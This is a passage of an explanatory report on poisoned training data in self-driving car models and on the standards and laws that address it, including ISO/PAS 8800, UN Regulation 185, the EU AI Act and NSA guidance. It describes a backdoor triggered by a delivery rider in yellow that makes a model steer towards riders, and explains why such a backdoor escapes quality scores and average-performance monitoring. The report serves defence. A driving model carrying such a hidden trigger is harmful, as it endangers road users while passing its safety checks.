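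The test scenes need to come from different sources than the training clips. If the same supplier provided both, the test may contain the same false manoeuvre, and the model could pass by copying it. Holding back 60 of the 300 rare clips for testing would remove a fifth of the training material for that scenario. Even if the model passed all 60, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

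Backdoors are the main problem this test misses. BadDreamer's quality scores were normal, so they didn't reveal the backdoor, and a set of rare scenes would contain the trigger only if it included a delivery rider in yellow. But testing with varied riders could have exposed the problem by accident, if the failures with the blue rider also occur with real riders.

Comparing versions of the model makes the test more sensitive. A developer can retrain the model without the clips from a doubtful source and run both versions on the same scenes. If only the original version drives towards riders, that source is the likely cause, although the developer must repeat the training runs to rule out chance. The comparison requires the lineage records from the beginning of the process.

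How suddenly a driving model's performance declines is an unreliable sign of whether it has been attacked. The NSA suggests that a gradual decline in a deployed model's performance usually comes from changes in the world, while a sudden, dramatic one is more likely to come from an attack. But a backdoor may leave a driving model's average performance unchanged for years, and a careless software update can also cause a sudden failure.

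### What standards and laws require

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles, comes closest to the checks described above because it calls for dataset integrity and traceability. It is not a law, so developers have to follow it only if a regulator or customer requires it. Its value also depends on how strict the developer's own tests are.

The United Nations rules take a broader approach. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries that belong to different vehicle agreements.

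The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). They cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some situations. Ordinary driver assistance falls under other rules, even if it uses the same kind of network.

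Under the UN rules on automated driving systems, manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the product, and their simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with fixed pass marks, according to a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a page that tracks the UN negotiations. A manufacturer could use signed data, lineage records and tests on rare scenes as evidence in its safety case. How much this protects against poisoned data depends on whether the assessors ask for such evidence and know how to judge it.

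A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer sends it to cars. Assessors could then examine the new data, but they could still miss a backdoor if they repeated only the old tests.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments to the rules in October 2026, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Poisoning could cause such a failure, because every car running the poisoned model would have the same backdoor.

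The EU's AI Act sets more explicit duties on data. Training data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and developers must take measures against data poisoning. But under the text adopted in 2024, these duties don't apply directly to AI safety components in vehicles that need EU type approval. Vehicle law still governs those components, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

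The EU's existing approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, require a safety management system and set criteria for assessing traffic scenarios and validation results, including those from simulation. They also specify which data manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use. A manufacturer therefore can't use the AI Act's exemption to avoid safety assessment, but that assessment focuses more on the system's safety than on the origin of each training clip.

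In the United States, the NSA document is advisory. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance doesn't single out carmakers or set an error rate that a dataset must meet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the American representative in the UN negotiations said in January 2026 that the United States intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment.
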